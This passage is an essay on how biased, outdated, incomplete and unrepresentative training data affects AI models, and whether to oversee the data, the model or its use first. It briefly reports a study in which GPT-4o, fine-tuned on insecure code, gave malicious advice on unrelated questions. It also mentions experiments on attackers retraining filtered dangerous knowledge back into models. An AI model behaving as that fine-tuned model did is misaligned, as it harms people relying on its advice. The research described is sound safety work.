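# Biased, outdated and unrepresentative training data: how it shapes AI behaviour, and whether to oversee the data or the model first

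## Training data, its four flaws and the places to oversee them

Training data is the text, images, records and human ratings from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. A training program feeds the model a very large number of examples and, when its output is wrong, adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. The model's later answers therefore depend on those examples rather than on rules that someone wrote. The examples can carry old prejudices, include facts that have since changed, leave out a subject, or represent one sort of person much more than another. People who agree that these flaws are a problem still disagree about whether to look for them in the data before training, in the finished model, or at the employer, hospital or public office that uses the model.

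### From web page to product

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and curate data. They then pretrain a model on it, which for a language model means training it to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples, ratings and tasks to turn it into an assistant. The last three stages are integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring with updates. Different organisations sometimes handle different stages.

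The Swiss language model Apertus is a good example to follow through these stages because its makers published their data recipe along with the model. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). But people with no connection to the project made the earliest choices about the data. Website owners decided what to publish and whether to let programs copy their pages, which they signal in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copied and archived the pages, and other teams cut that archive down into datasets. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists the datasets used for the model, and every English web collection among them derives from Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu, for example, keeps only pages that a classifier (a small model that sorts text) rates as educational. The people who built that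 classifier decided what counts as educational before Apertus existed. The loose version of FineWeb-Edu keeps about a third of the original dataset, and the strict version keeps about a tenth.

The Apertus team then applied its own filters. It checked the robots.txt files of the largest web domains as of January 2025 and deleted pages, some collected as early as 2013, whose owners had since barred AI crawlers. This removed about 8% of the English tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and 4% of the multilingual ones. The team also replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers. In nine languages, it used examples labelled by outside annotators to score general web text for toxicity, then removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents. It applied quality filters only to the 20 languages with the most data. For nearly 1,800 others, it used the text as it appeared in the multilingual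 source dataset, apart from removing the opted-out pages and replacing personal data.

Developers also choose the proportions of their training data. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them not English, in five stages that moved from broad web text towards more mathematics, code and strictly filtered pages. To pick the later mixtures, the team trained small models on candidate datasets and compared them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring models. The best addition raised the average score from 0.447 to 0.454, and the team chose the large model's data on margins of that size. The final stage also included instructions and worked tasks. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) calls such phases midtraining, because they sit between general pretraining and the narrower training that follows. A German consortium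 made a different choice for its model, Soofi S. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team deliberately raised the share of German, to 15.3% of the pool it built for the second phase.

For post-training, the Apertus team assembled about 3.8 million example prompts and answers, including 46,000 in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 speakers. It excluded datasets with restrictive licences, although this lowered the average benchmark score from 0.443 to 0.417 in a trial on the smaller model. The team then trained the model to give answers that score well with reward models, which learn to imitate human preferences, and against a written Swiss AI Charter. The people who rated answers and those who drafted the charter therefore influenced the model's behaviour at this stage.

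Other organisations decide what the model is used for. According to CSCS (2026), which announced version 1.5 in July 2026, the Canton of Ticino runs a translation service for sensitive government documents on Apertus, and a Basel newsroom uses it to prepare local political news. The digital agency Liip runs a chatbot called ZüriCityGPT on Apertus. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the chatbot as a retrieval system, which looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. The model's makers had warned against deploying Apertus without adapting it to the particular use and testing it further, which leaves much of the work to the canton, the newsroom and the agency.

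Some of the work of dealing with these flaws also falls to users. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of the 385 whose answers could be classified, 52% reported that the systems did not fit their language or culture, and 34% reported unreliable or locally irrelevant answers. People who reported the second problem checked the output more often than the rest (91.5% against 80.8%). These self-reports cannot separate the effect of training data from that of, say, product design.

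Few models can be traced like this. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 releases with publicly available weights on 24 criteria for disclosing how the developer pretrained the model. The average score was 8.9. Two releases gave an adequate account of which languages the data contained, and three of which subject areas. When each release was compared with the one before it, the score fell in 11 cases and rose in six. A low score reflects only what the developer published, and the developer may well have checked its data without publishing the results. But outsiders cannot rely on checks they cannot see. By contrast, the corpus behind *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of research models, has a licence that permits redistribution, so anyone can regenerate the text that the models read at any step of training.

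### Four flaws in one chatbot

Suppose a regional benefits office wants a chatbot that tells people what they can claim and how. It takes a ready-made language model and trains it further on caseworkers' notes, rate tables, guidance leaflets and several years of enquiries from its own files.

Biased data contains slanted judgements, labels or associations, even if it includes every group. For example, some caseworkers might describe claimants with foreign names as "evasive" far more often than others who gave the same answers. The chatbot trained on their notes would learn this association and ask claimants with such names for extra proof. Adding more notes by the same caseworkers would only strengthen the association.

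Stale data was correct when somebody collected it but is now out of date. The office saved last year's weekly rate for carers, parliament then raised the rate, and the chatbot still gives the old figure. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced or careless. Every language model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and facts keep changing after that date.

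Incomplete data lacks a subject, group or kind of case. The files contain nothing about a rare payment for people with a lung disease from a trade that has died out. Asked about it, the chatbot may deny that the payment exists or give the rules of a more common benefit instead. Cleaning the data can also create gaps. Ul Islam and Zaman cite an earlier audit of C4, a widely used web corpus, which found that its filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities.

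Training data is unrepresentative when its proportions differ from those of the people or cases the model will be used for. Nine in ten of the old enquiries came from the city, but a third of claimants live in the countryside. The rural cases in the files are accurate, but there are too few of them, so the chatbot treats a farm worker's seasonal earnings as a monthly salary. If there were no rural cases at all, the data would be incomplete, so the difference between the two flaws is one of degree. A single set of files can easily have all four flaws at once.

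### The world, the data and the model

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) helps explain why these flaws behave differently. The paper uses three overlapping circles: S is what the real-world task requires, D is what the training and test data contain, and M is what the model has learned. Ordinary testing compares M with D. For example, the benefits office might hold back a fifth of its old cases and check whether the chatbot reproduces the caseworkers' decisions. If those cases carry the same prejudice and outdated rates as the training cases, the chatbot will score well by repeating them.

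The caseworkers' prejudice is in D and M but outside S (M ∩ D ∩ ¬S), because the model has learned a pattern in the data that a fair benefits service would not include. The rare lung-disease payment is only in S (S ∩ ¬D ∩ ¬M), because it exists in the world but not in the files or the chatbot. The shortage of rural cases belongs where all three circles overlap (M ∩ D ∩ S), because rural claims exist in the world, in the files and, to some extent, in the model. However, they are too rare in the files, and training fits the model to the majority. A diagram of overlapping circles can show where that problem lies but not how large it is.

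Maghool and Ceravolo include outdated data twice in their scheme, first as drift over time, which they list as a form of biased data, and then as a frozen snapshot of the world, which they treat as a form of missing data. The carer's rate fits both descriptions, because the data and the model contain last year's figure, which is no longer true, and lack this year's. If an office only deletes the old table, its chatbot has no rate to give. If it adds the new table but keeps the old one, the chatbot learns two different rates.

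The scheme's weak spot is S. An official table settles what S should contain for the carer's rate, but somebody has to decide what fairness requires in the treatment of claimants. Maghool and Ceravolo hold that bias has meaning only against a chosen reference, and they concede that nobody can write S out in full. An inspector of the office's files can therefore confirm a wrong rate in minutes, but could argue for weeks over whether "evasive" fairly described a particular claimant.

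### Three kinds of oversight

Data oversight means rules, records and checks for datasets before or during training. In the benefits office, an auditor would check the dates on the rate tables, count the rural cases and read a sample of the notes. The data audits that Maghool and Ceravolo describe also compare the data with the situations the model will handle, and search for proxies, which are seemingly neutral fields, such as a postcode, from which a model can infer a person's race.

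Model oversight consists of tests, audits and limits on a trained model, regardless of its training data. A tester could submit the same claim under two different names and see whether the answer changes. This test requires no access to the case notes used for training, which is a large part of its appeal when developers don't share their data.

Use oversight attaches duties to a particular application, such as hiring, diagnosis or, here, advice on benefits. The office might have to log complaints, let claimants reach a human being and recheck the chatbot whenever the rates change. The use also affects whether the data is suitable. Maghool and Ceravolo give the example of a toxic-comment filter trained on public forums. When a company moves it into a private messaging app, it flags slang and sarcasm between friends. The same dataset is unrepresentative in the new setting. So nobody can certify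 a dataset as representative in general, only for a stated purpose.

Retrieval complicates the division because the documents a chatbot looks up when answering a question are not training data, so an audit of the training data would miss them. An old leaflet among them produces the same wrong rate as one in the training files. Whoever runs the chatbot is responsible for keeping these documents current, so this work belongs to oversight of use.

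### What "first" can mean

The plainest meaning of "first" is earlier in time. That order is trivial for a single model, because the data has to exist before the model can be tested, but less so for a product that its makers keep revising. Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, told CSCS that version 1.5 incorporates feedback from the first release, so experience with one model in use came before the training of the next.

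"First" can also mean having priority for money and staff. If the benefits office has two auditors and a month, every day they spend reading case notes is a day they can't spend testing the chatbot. The work they do first doesn't have to get most of the budget. They could start with a quick look at the data, then spend most of the month on tests.

In law, the "first" duty is the one the other duties depend on. The European Union's AI Act applies its data quality requirements to high-risk uses, so the duty to examine a system's data depends on what the system is used for, even though engineers work with the data long before anyone uses the product.

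The question is whether people who want to prevent harm from flawed training data should put the data first or the model and its uses, and in which of these senses. The answer depends largely on how much bad behaviour starts in the data. Maghool and Ceravolo trace some distortions to the goal that developers set in training, the score at which a system turns a probability into a yes or a no, and the design of the screen. Inspecting a dataset would not reveal those. The answer also depends on whether later steps such as post-training and retrieval remove the flaws that came from the data or only hide them, and on whether tests of the finished model, or the model itself, can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. For example, a benefit missing from the data is hard to test for if the tester has never heard of it either.

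No team of auditors can read 15 trillion tokens. They have to rely on samples and on classifiers that make mistakes, and for most models outsiders cannot get access to the data at all. Legal duties might change what goes into a dataset, or they might only add paperwork. Whether to oversee the data or the model first may also depend on the flaw. One person with the official table can correct a stale rate, but the prejudice in the case notes may show only when somebody compares hundreds of similar claims.

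## The case for overseeing training data first

University researchers, medical statisticians and at least one organisation that advises the United Nations would start with the data. They fear different harms, but they agree that a flaw is easiest to correct before a model has learned it. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data argued this in a 2026 brief for a UN working group on data governance, on which its chief executive, Claire Melamed, represents civil society. According to the brief, data governance addresses problems "at their source, rather than attempting solutions at the model layer". The Partnership counts timeliness and completeness among the qualities of good training data, so its argument covers an outdated benefit rate as well as prejudiced case notes.

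### Size, compute and data

Gupta, Walker and colleagues made an early version of the case in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). They objected that governments were deciding which models to regulate based on the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) or compute (the total amount of arithmetic that training takes). President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set it at 10^25. Gupta and colleagues listed compute estimates for well-known models of the time. None reached the American threshold, and two, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, passed the European one.

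Their main example is image segmentation, in which a model marks the part of a picture that shows a particular object. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a common test called RefCOCO, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The score is the overlap between the region the model marks and the correct region, as a percentage of the total area the two cover, so 100 would be a perfect match. Officials who went by size alone would have examined PaliGemma and ignored UniLSeg, which does this job better.

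That comparison is better evidence about size than about data, because UniLSeg specialises in segmentation while PaliGemma does many things, and the two differ in design as well as training data. Gupta and colleagues also cite a result that is closer to their point. Researchers further trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to use retrieved documents, and it then gave better answers than GPT-3.5, which otherwise beats it easily.

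Gupta and colleagues conclude that a model alone is not harmful, and that the danger comes from combining it with particular data for a particular purpose. They define data more broadly than most, as anything a model is exposed to in training or in use, so an outdated leaflet in a chatbot's document store would also count as a data problem.

### One dataset, many models

A flawed dataset can spoil every model trained on it. For example, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two public datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete at analysing it. Neither dataset came with any account of when, where, why or how it was collected, and the researchers could not establish that either was authentic. They found 125 studies that had used the datasets to build models for predicting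 patients' health. They also found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and 86 review articles that cited models from these studies.

Journals had retracted seven of the articles by July 2026, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where statistician and study co-author Adrian Barnett works. Journals retract papers one at a time, and meanwhile anyone can download the data and build another model. Nobody knows yet how common such datasets are. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 more from Kaggle to find out, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

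*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) describes a similar problem inside a single model. In most institutions an important decision passes through several people, so one person can catch another's mistake. A model merges much of that judgement into one set of weights, so a systematic flaw reaches every copy at once unless something later in the chain catches it. Reliability engineers call this a common-mode failure, where spares don't help because they all have the same defect. In the benefits office, a caseworker who distrusts foreign names affects only their own claimants, and a colleague might notice, whereas a chatbot that has learned the same bias applies it to every claimant.

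However, a fix to a model also reaches all of its copies. The reach of a fix is therefore a reason to oversee the data first mainly when several developers use the same dataset, such as Common Crawl or a popular Kaggle one. This reason is much weaker for the benefits office's own files, which only one chatbot uses.

Another argument for overseeing data first is that data work gets too little money and staff. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection and wildlife protection in India, the United States and several African countries. Their paper, *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, takes its title from a remark by one of them. Publications and jobs went to people who built models, and clients were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. In all, 92% of those interviewed had experienced a "data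 cascade", in which a problem with the data causes growing trouble at later stages, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in one project. These are people's own accounts, from fields where good data is scarce, so 92% isn't a rate for AI in general. But the researchers found that early intervention could often have prevented the cascades, which is a reason to move some of the budget to data work.

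### Taking data out again

The Partnership also warns in its brief that data can be "difficult or impossible to remove" once a model has learned from it. Training spreads the effect of each document across many weights, where it mixes with the effects of all the others, so the model contains no file that somebody could delete.

Researchers who try to reverse this call their field machine unlearning. *Position* (2026), a conference paper, sets a strict standard for success, which is that the treated model should resemble one retrained from the start on all the original data except the part to be forgotten. Retraining a large model for every correction would be very expensive, so researchers look for cheaper approximations, but these are hard to check. A model that merely declines to answer questions about the removed data can appear to have forgotten it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) surveyed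 the methods in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* and concluded that tests of the model cannot show that the content is gone from the databases and memory around the model, or that later updates won't bring it back.

Keeping material out of the training data seems to work better than adding safeguards afterwards, at least for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data, then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar comparison on models of 1.8 billion parameters. When individual tokens had been removed from the training data, an attacker needed 13 times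 as many tokens to restore the knowledge as when an unlearning method had been used. Filtering out whole documents raised the number by a factor of only 1.5. The advantage over unlearning grew with the size of the model, although 1.8 billion parameters is small for a commercial model.

These experiments assume an attacker who wants the knowledge back. An attacker is unlikely to want to restore the prejudices of the benefits office's chatbot, so for bias the question is whether ordinary post-training removes them. Mostly it doesn't seem to. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found that bias appears very early in pretraining and changes little afterwards. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers trained different pretrained models on each other's instruction data, and the models largely kept their original biases. That study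 measured systematic errors of judgement of the kind psychologists find in people, rather than prejudice against a group. Developers also steer post-training with reward models, which are themselves built on pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that these reward models carry over biases that further preference data did not remove.

Some biases, however, are not so hard to remove. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also found that ordinary fine-tuning leaves stereotypes in place, but a method that targeted them directly reduced them within a few hundred training steps. The correction still worked when the researchers transferred it from base versions of Llama and Mistral to the assistants built on them. So developers can reduce a bias late in development if they know which one they are looking for.

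Even after training, outdated knowledge is easier to remove if somebody has kept the training data and can search it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) deals with programming commands that models learned from older code but that software makers have since deprecated, meaning that they advise against using them. An unlearning method needs examples of what to remove. The original training corpus would supply the most direct ones, but developers often don't release it.

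### What a tester thinks to ask

Testing the chatbot can reveal a fault, but a pass shows only how it handles the questions in the test. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur make this point about dangerous abilities in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024, revised 2025). They say that tests indicate the least a model can do and may miss abilities that nobody expected. Tests for bias have the same limit. Swapping the names on a claim can reveal that the chatbot distrusts foreign names, but not that it misreads a farm worker's earnings.

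In one project studied by Sambasivan and colleagues, a team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After deployment, patrollers disputed its predictions, and the developers learned that most poaching attacks were missing from their data. Testing the model on held-back records could not have revealed this, because those records would have had the same gap. If the patrollers had followed the predictions, they might have concentrated on some areas and driven the poachers to others. Talking to the patrollers for an hour before training might have been enough to prevent the problem.

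Developers in the study also tended to judge their data by the accuracy of the whole system. They could tell from a low score that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the data, the model or the equipment.

Still, data auditors, like testers, find only what they look for. Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice in answer to unrelated questions. This supports Singhal's point that data can override the safeguards trained into a model. But an auditor who read the dataset beforehand would have seen bad code and had little reason to expect bad advice about anything else. Somebody had to question the trained model to discover that. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves accept that some behaviour may not trace back clearly to particular training examples.

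The most common type of data cascade is also a problem for the data-first view. It affected 54.7% of the people interviewed and arose when systems were used in messy or changing real-world conditions. Some of these faults took two or three years to appear, almost always after the system was in use. For example, models trained on spotless images to detect eye disease failed when there were specks of dust. An auditor could have predicted that by comparing the training images with a clinic's own. Another model missed traffic violations because the weather had moved a camera, which no audit of the training data could have predicted.

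### Records of where data came from

Provenance records show where data came from, who collected it and how, under what licence, and how it was later processed. According to the Partnership's brief, they make it possible to tell a failure of data governance from a failure of model design. That matters because the two need different fixes, often by different people.

Suppose the benefits chatbot keeps misreading the income of farm workers. If the records show that rural cases are scarce, the office has good reason to collect more of them. If rural cases are as common in the records as rural claimants are among all claimants, the office should look elsewhere first, perhaps at an online form that asks for monthly income and has nowhere to enter seasonal earnings. Without records, the office might spend months gathering data it already has enough of. The records would only narrow the search,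 though. To be sure of the cause, the office would have to change one thing and test the chatbot again.

A common format for these records is the datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021 by analogy with the specifications that come with electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a datasheet contains: the dataset's purpose and contents, how it was collected, processed and labelled, its suitable and unsuitable uses, and who distributes and maintains it. It also recommends that organisations add a training dataset to their registers only if it has a datasheet.

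A check of this kind would have stopped the two Kaggle datasets. Gibson and colleagues compared them with nine reporting items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models, and QUT reports that they scored zero out of nine. In *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, Dominy draws the same lesson from a Kaggle collection of unverified images of children and argues for enforced provenance systems. Enforcement is needed because a datasheet is only as reliable as the person who fills it in, and people do neglect the task. In the interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues, 20.8% of interviewees reported cascades caused by poor documentation between organisations. Some had to discard an entire dataset, and they had usually noticed the problem by chance.

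### From dangerous knowledge to everyday flaws

Gupta and colleagues mention bias only briefly, and Hausenloy and colleagues say their primary concern is catastrophic risk. Both groups mainly want to prevent models from learning things like how to design a weapon. Only some of their reasoning also applies to biased or outdated data.

The objection to size thresholds applies well to biased and outdated training data. An employer could train a small model on its own past hiring decisions, using far too little compute to reach any threshold, and the model could still reject people unfairly. A model's size also doesn't affect whether its rate tables are out of date. The argument about what tests miss applies to both flaws.

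The argument for filtering is harder to apply to bias. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model is extremely unlikely to reveal a person's social security number if the number was never in its training data. This works for material that a filter can pick out, although even then filtering has limits, because a model can combine harmless pieces of information. In their example, a model infers how to build a toy rocket from ordinary physics and chemistry textbooks. A prejudice in case notes may be spread over thousands of entries, each of which looks reasonable by itself. If the office deleted every note about a claimant with a foreign name, it would replace biased data with incomplete data, and the chatbot would have less information about those claimants. Hausenloy and colleagues see a related dilemma with racist text, because developers might want to filter it out but a model may need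 it in training to recognise racism. Hausenloy and colleagues don't try to settle what counts as harmful. They propose that developers report such decisions so that the public can hold them to account.

Filtering helps even less with outdated data, because no check before training can catch a figure that parliament changes a month later. The record of dates is still useful after training, so the office can use it to identify which answers to recheck. Filtering also cannot fix gaps or shortages, which require adding data.

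The same division runs through the policies that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. They would introduce five main measures in three phases:

- In the first phase, people who publish dangerous material would insert canary tokens, which are unique strings of characters registered with a public authority. Developers would have to search their training data for these strings and exclude any document that contains one.
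- The second phase would require developers and data vendors to report their datasets to an auditor, and vendors to verify who their customers are, as banks do.
- The third, which the authors would add only if necessary, would make developers filter out harmful content and protect their datasets against theft.

Customer checks and protection against theft target people with something to hide, so they would not reveal that a caseworker distrusted foreign names. A canary token helps only once somebody has recognised a document as harmful. Reporting is the most useful of the five for ordinary flaws, because an auditor who knows a dataset's sources and composition can look for old tables and missing groups. However, the reporting duty would apply only to developers above a threshold, initially based on the cost of training, so it would miss the hiring model and very probably UniLSeg.

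### Policing something anyone can copy

The main objection to putting data first is that data is very hard to police. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves point out that one person's use of a dataset doesn't reduce what is left for others, that copying costs almost nothing, and that a hard drive is enough to move data in secret. Developers can also generate synthetic data with a model they already have. Most data rules rely on tracking data from its producers to the developer, so they miss synthetic data made in-house. In their 2025 revision, they still judged synthetic data no substitute for data from people, but expected it might eventually become the main source for the most advanced models. The Partnership asks for labels on synthetic data, which would help with honest suppliers.

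Singhal wants governments to "govern the data before the model" by setting rules in advance on what data developers may gather and train on, and for what purposes. Existing laws in China and the EU require lawful sources or a published summary, but he thinks they lack enforcement that is independent of what developers report. He argues that outsiders can detect and measure the compute needed to train a frontier model, even though the data itself may be easy to hide. A breach at that scale would then be a matter for national authorities and licensing.

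Singhal concedes that compute shows that training took place, but not which data the developer used. To help identify the data, he proposes canary tokens and dataset inference, a statistical method for estimating whether a model was trained on a given dataset. He accepts that neither proves compliance. Dataset inference also requires a known dataset to test for, and an investigator is unlikely to have a copy of synthetic data that a developer made and kept in-house.

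Singhal's detection method would also miss small models because they need little compute, even though he cites Gupta and colleagues to show that a small model with the right data can match a large one. It would certainly miss a benefits office that trains a ready-made model on a few years of case notes. He also accepts that safeguards on the model are necessary and leaves open how effective they are.

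For ordinary flaws, though, secrecy is often not the obstacle. The benefits office has its own files and can open them to an auditor right away. Kaggle's datasets are public, but getting a bad one removed was still difficult. Barnett told the company that a third collection, of faces supposedly showing signs of stroke, was scientific nonsense. It included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a different condition. According to Retraction Watch, that complaint had no effect. He then matched four of the photographs to a paper in a Canadian dental journal, the journal complained about copyright, and Kaggle took the collection down. The stroke dataset that he and his colleagues had investigated earlier was still online. In a new preprint in July, researchers defended using that dataset because more than 100 research articles had done so, a figure they took from the study that had warned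 against it.

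## The case for overseeing the model or its use first

The case for overseeing models first starts with the answers people receive. People who ask the benefits chatbot about a carer's payment never see the case notes it learned from, but a wrong or unfair answer can cost them money. A tester can ask the chatbot for this year's rate and compare the reply with the official table in a minute. This test catches an old figure whether it came from pretraining, the office's own files or a leaflet the chatbot had just looked up, and the developer doesn't need to open up its training data.

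A related view is that oversight should start with how the model is used. The same model can be harmless in one job and harmful in another, so supporters of this view would place the main duties on the employer, hospital or benefits office that uses it. They agree with people who would oversee the model first that bias is not simply a data problem, a question AI researchers argued about publicly in June 2020.

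### The Obama photograph

PULSE, a model from Duke University, takes a small, blurred picture of a face and generates a sharp one that would match the original if shrunk to the same size. When a Twitter user gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it returned a white man. According to Synced (2020), Brad Wyble of Penn State University wrote that the image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He said that PULSE made everyone look white because it relied on a network trained on Flickr Face HQ, which contains mainly pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

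LeCun had good reason to suspect the data. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* mentions an analysis of part of the collection that found far more white men and women than Black women. PULSE's makers also blamed the imbalance. After they retrained it on a more varied collection of faces, its accuracy on race still varied between 79% and 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*.

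Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and was the lead author of the datasheet proposal, told LeCun, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the tweets that followed. LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause. He listed five: the data, the features (the measurements a model works from), the architecture, the objective that training pursues, and the way people deploy the system. But he still considered data the main one. He argued that engineers had designed most features by hand seven years earlier, which introduced bias, whereas networks now learn their own features from raw pixels. He also argued that choosing one type of network over another doesn't favour one type of person.

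Other researchers thought he had dismissed the remaining causes too quickly. El Mahdi El Mhamdi asked people to imagine a system trained on the whole American population. He wrote that almost everyone would look white if it minimised the average error, but more people might look Black if it minimised the median error. In the simplest case, the effect is the reverse. Suppose skin tone runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (light), and 70 people in 100 score 1 while 30 score 0. The single guess with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.7, and the one with the smallest absolute error is the median, 1. His broader point still holds, because the two rules produce different faces from identical data.

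LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training. Alex Rubinsteyn answered that this is also an algorithmic choice. He had a point, since the engineer changes only how often the training program draws each picture, not the collection itself, so part of the dispute was about terminology.

LeCun also said that this sort of bias was far more serious "in a deployed product than in an academic paper", according to a Verge article reposted by the AI Incident Database. That is close to the use-first view. In the same article, Deborah Raji, who researches AI accountability, called the failure to test for the problem astounding negligence. One photograph and a free online demo were enough to find it. Someone who spent an hour counting faces in the dataset would probably have predicted it too, so either kind of check would have worked for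 PULSE.

### Different results from the same data

Hooker (2021) makes a more technical argument in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*. Developers who try to fix data usually sample some records more often or give them more weight. This is expensive, and it works only if they know in advance which sensitive features cause the bias and have complete labels for those features and all their proxies. The benefits office could not meet these conditions. Its files contain names and postcodes but no field for ethnicity, so nobody could rebalance them by ethnicity without guessing.

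Designers have other options, because their choices affect which groups get accurate results. Hooker gives the examples of training length and differential privacy, which adds noise so that outsiders cannot recover any one person's record. Both can change a model's accuracy for groups that are scarce in the data. Noise that hides one person can easily obscure the patterns in a small group's data. However, these design choices worsen the effects of an existing shortage, so they don't show that a model can be unfair when the data has no shortage.

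The philosopher Catherine Stinson gives examples that come closer in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), which distinguishes where a bias is located from who is to blame for it. One example is k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into a chosen number of clusters. It places the centres of the clusters so that the total distance from the points to their nearest centres is as small as possible. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group far away, a k-means program asked for two clusters can put both centres in the large group.

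In a simplified version, the benefits office wants to open two advice centres on a long road. A hundred claimants live at kilometre 0, another hundred at kilometre 10 and five at kilometre 30. To minimise total travel, the office should build at 0 and 10. The five distant claimants then travel 20 kilometres each, which makes 100 in all. To minimise the longest journey, it should build at 5 and 30. Nobody then travels more than 5 kilometres, but the total rises to 1,000. The addresses are complete and correct in both cases, so checking them cannot settle which plan is fairer. That depends on what the office owes to the five distant claimants.

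Stinson gives a real example, the 2020 A-level results in the UK. After the exams were cancelled because of COVID-19, an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to bring them into line with previous years. The model could not predict an A* for any student, however good, at a school where no one had earned an A* before. The data included every school's past results. In Stinson's view, the fault lay in how the model used a school's history to grade an individual.

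Researchers can test the claim about design more directly by leaving the training data alone and changing only the finished model. Developers do this routinely when they quantize a model, storing each weight less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions of them on 13 bias datasets. Even where the overall bias score showed no significant change, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, and bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups while improving by up to 14.1% for others. Answers the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

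Pruning can have a larger effect. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models questions that did not give enough information to answer, so the right reply was always "unknown". When they removed half the weights of Mistral-7B with the Wanda method, its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3.5%, so a developer relying on it would have noticed almost nothing. The same pruning barely changed the share for the other two models, Gemma and Phi. They became much more biased only when 70% of their weights were removed, and by then their perplexity had worsened several times over. This kind of pruning also saved no storage or time on the hardware used in the study, so developers have little reason to adopt it there.

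Rath and Maliakkal think that pruning damages a model's ability to recognise that it lacks information, so the model falls back on the strongest pattern from pretraining. If they are right, the stereotype came from the data, and compression determined whether users saw it. A data auditor might find the stereotype but could not tell which compressed version would express it. Whether compression will increase or reduce bias is also unpredictable. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), 26 of 50 compressed configurations gave fewer biased answers than the originals, but 20 of those 26 also declined to answer too often. A small Qwen model became more biased in all 11 social categories. The only safe course is to test the version people will use.

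A bias can even change direction between the data and the model. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows this with a theoretical model from economics. Suppose a manager dislikes foreign applicants and hires only the outstanding ones, and the firm records how well each employee then performs. Foreign employees will look better than average in those records. A model trained to predict performance will therefore favour foreign applicants, and the more prejudiced the manager was, the more it will favour them. This happens only if the firm has no results for the people it turned away, the manager acts from dislike, and the manager notices qualities in applicants that the records leave out. It would not happen at the benefits office, where the chatbot learns from the caseworkers' own judgement that somebody was "evasive". An auditor who knew only that a prejudiced person had produced the data would make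 the same prediction in both cases and be wrong in one.

*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists more than forty potential sources of bias across six stages of a project, and *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) groups sources of harm into seven categories, from data collection to deployment. These lists help in deciding where to look, but they don't show how much each source contributes, so data could be one entry out of forty and still cause most of the harm.

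### Proving discrimination

A manager accused of discrimination can lie about their reasons, or may not know them. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision. They consider screening decisions, such as whom to hire or whom to jail before trial, and distinguish two programs. The "trainer" learns from past cases and produces the "screener", which scores each new candidate.

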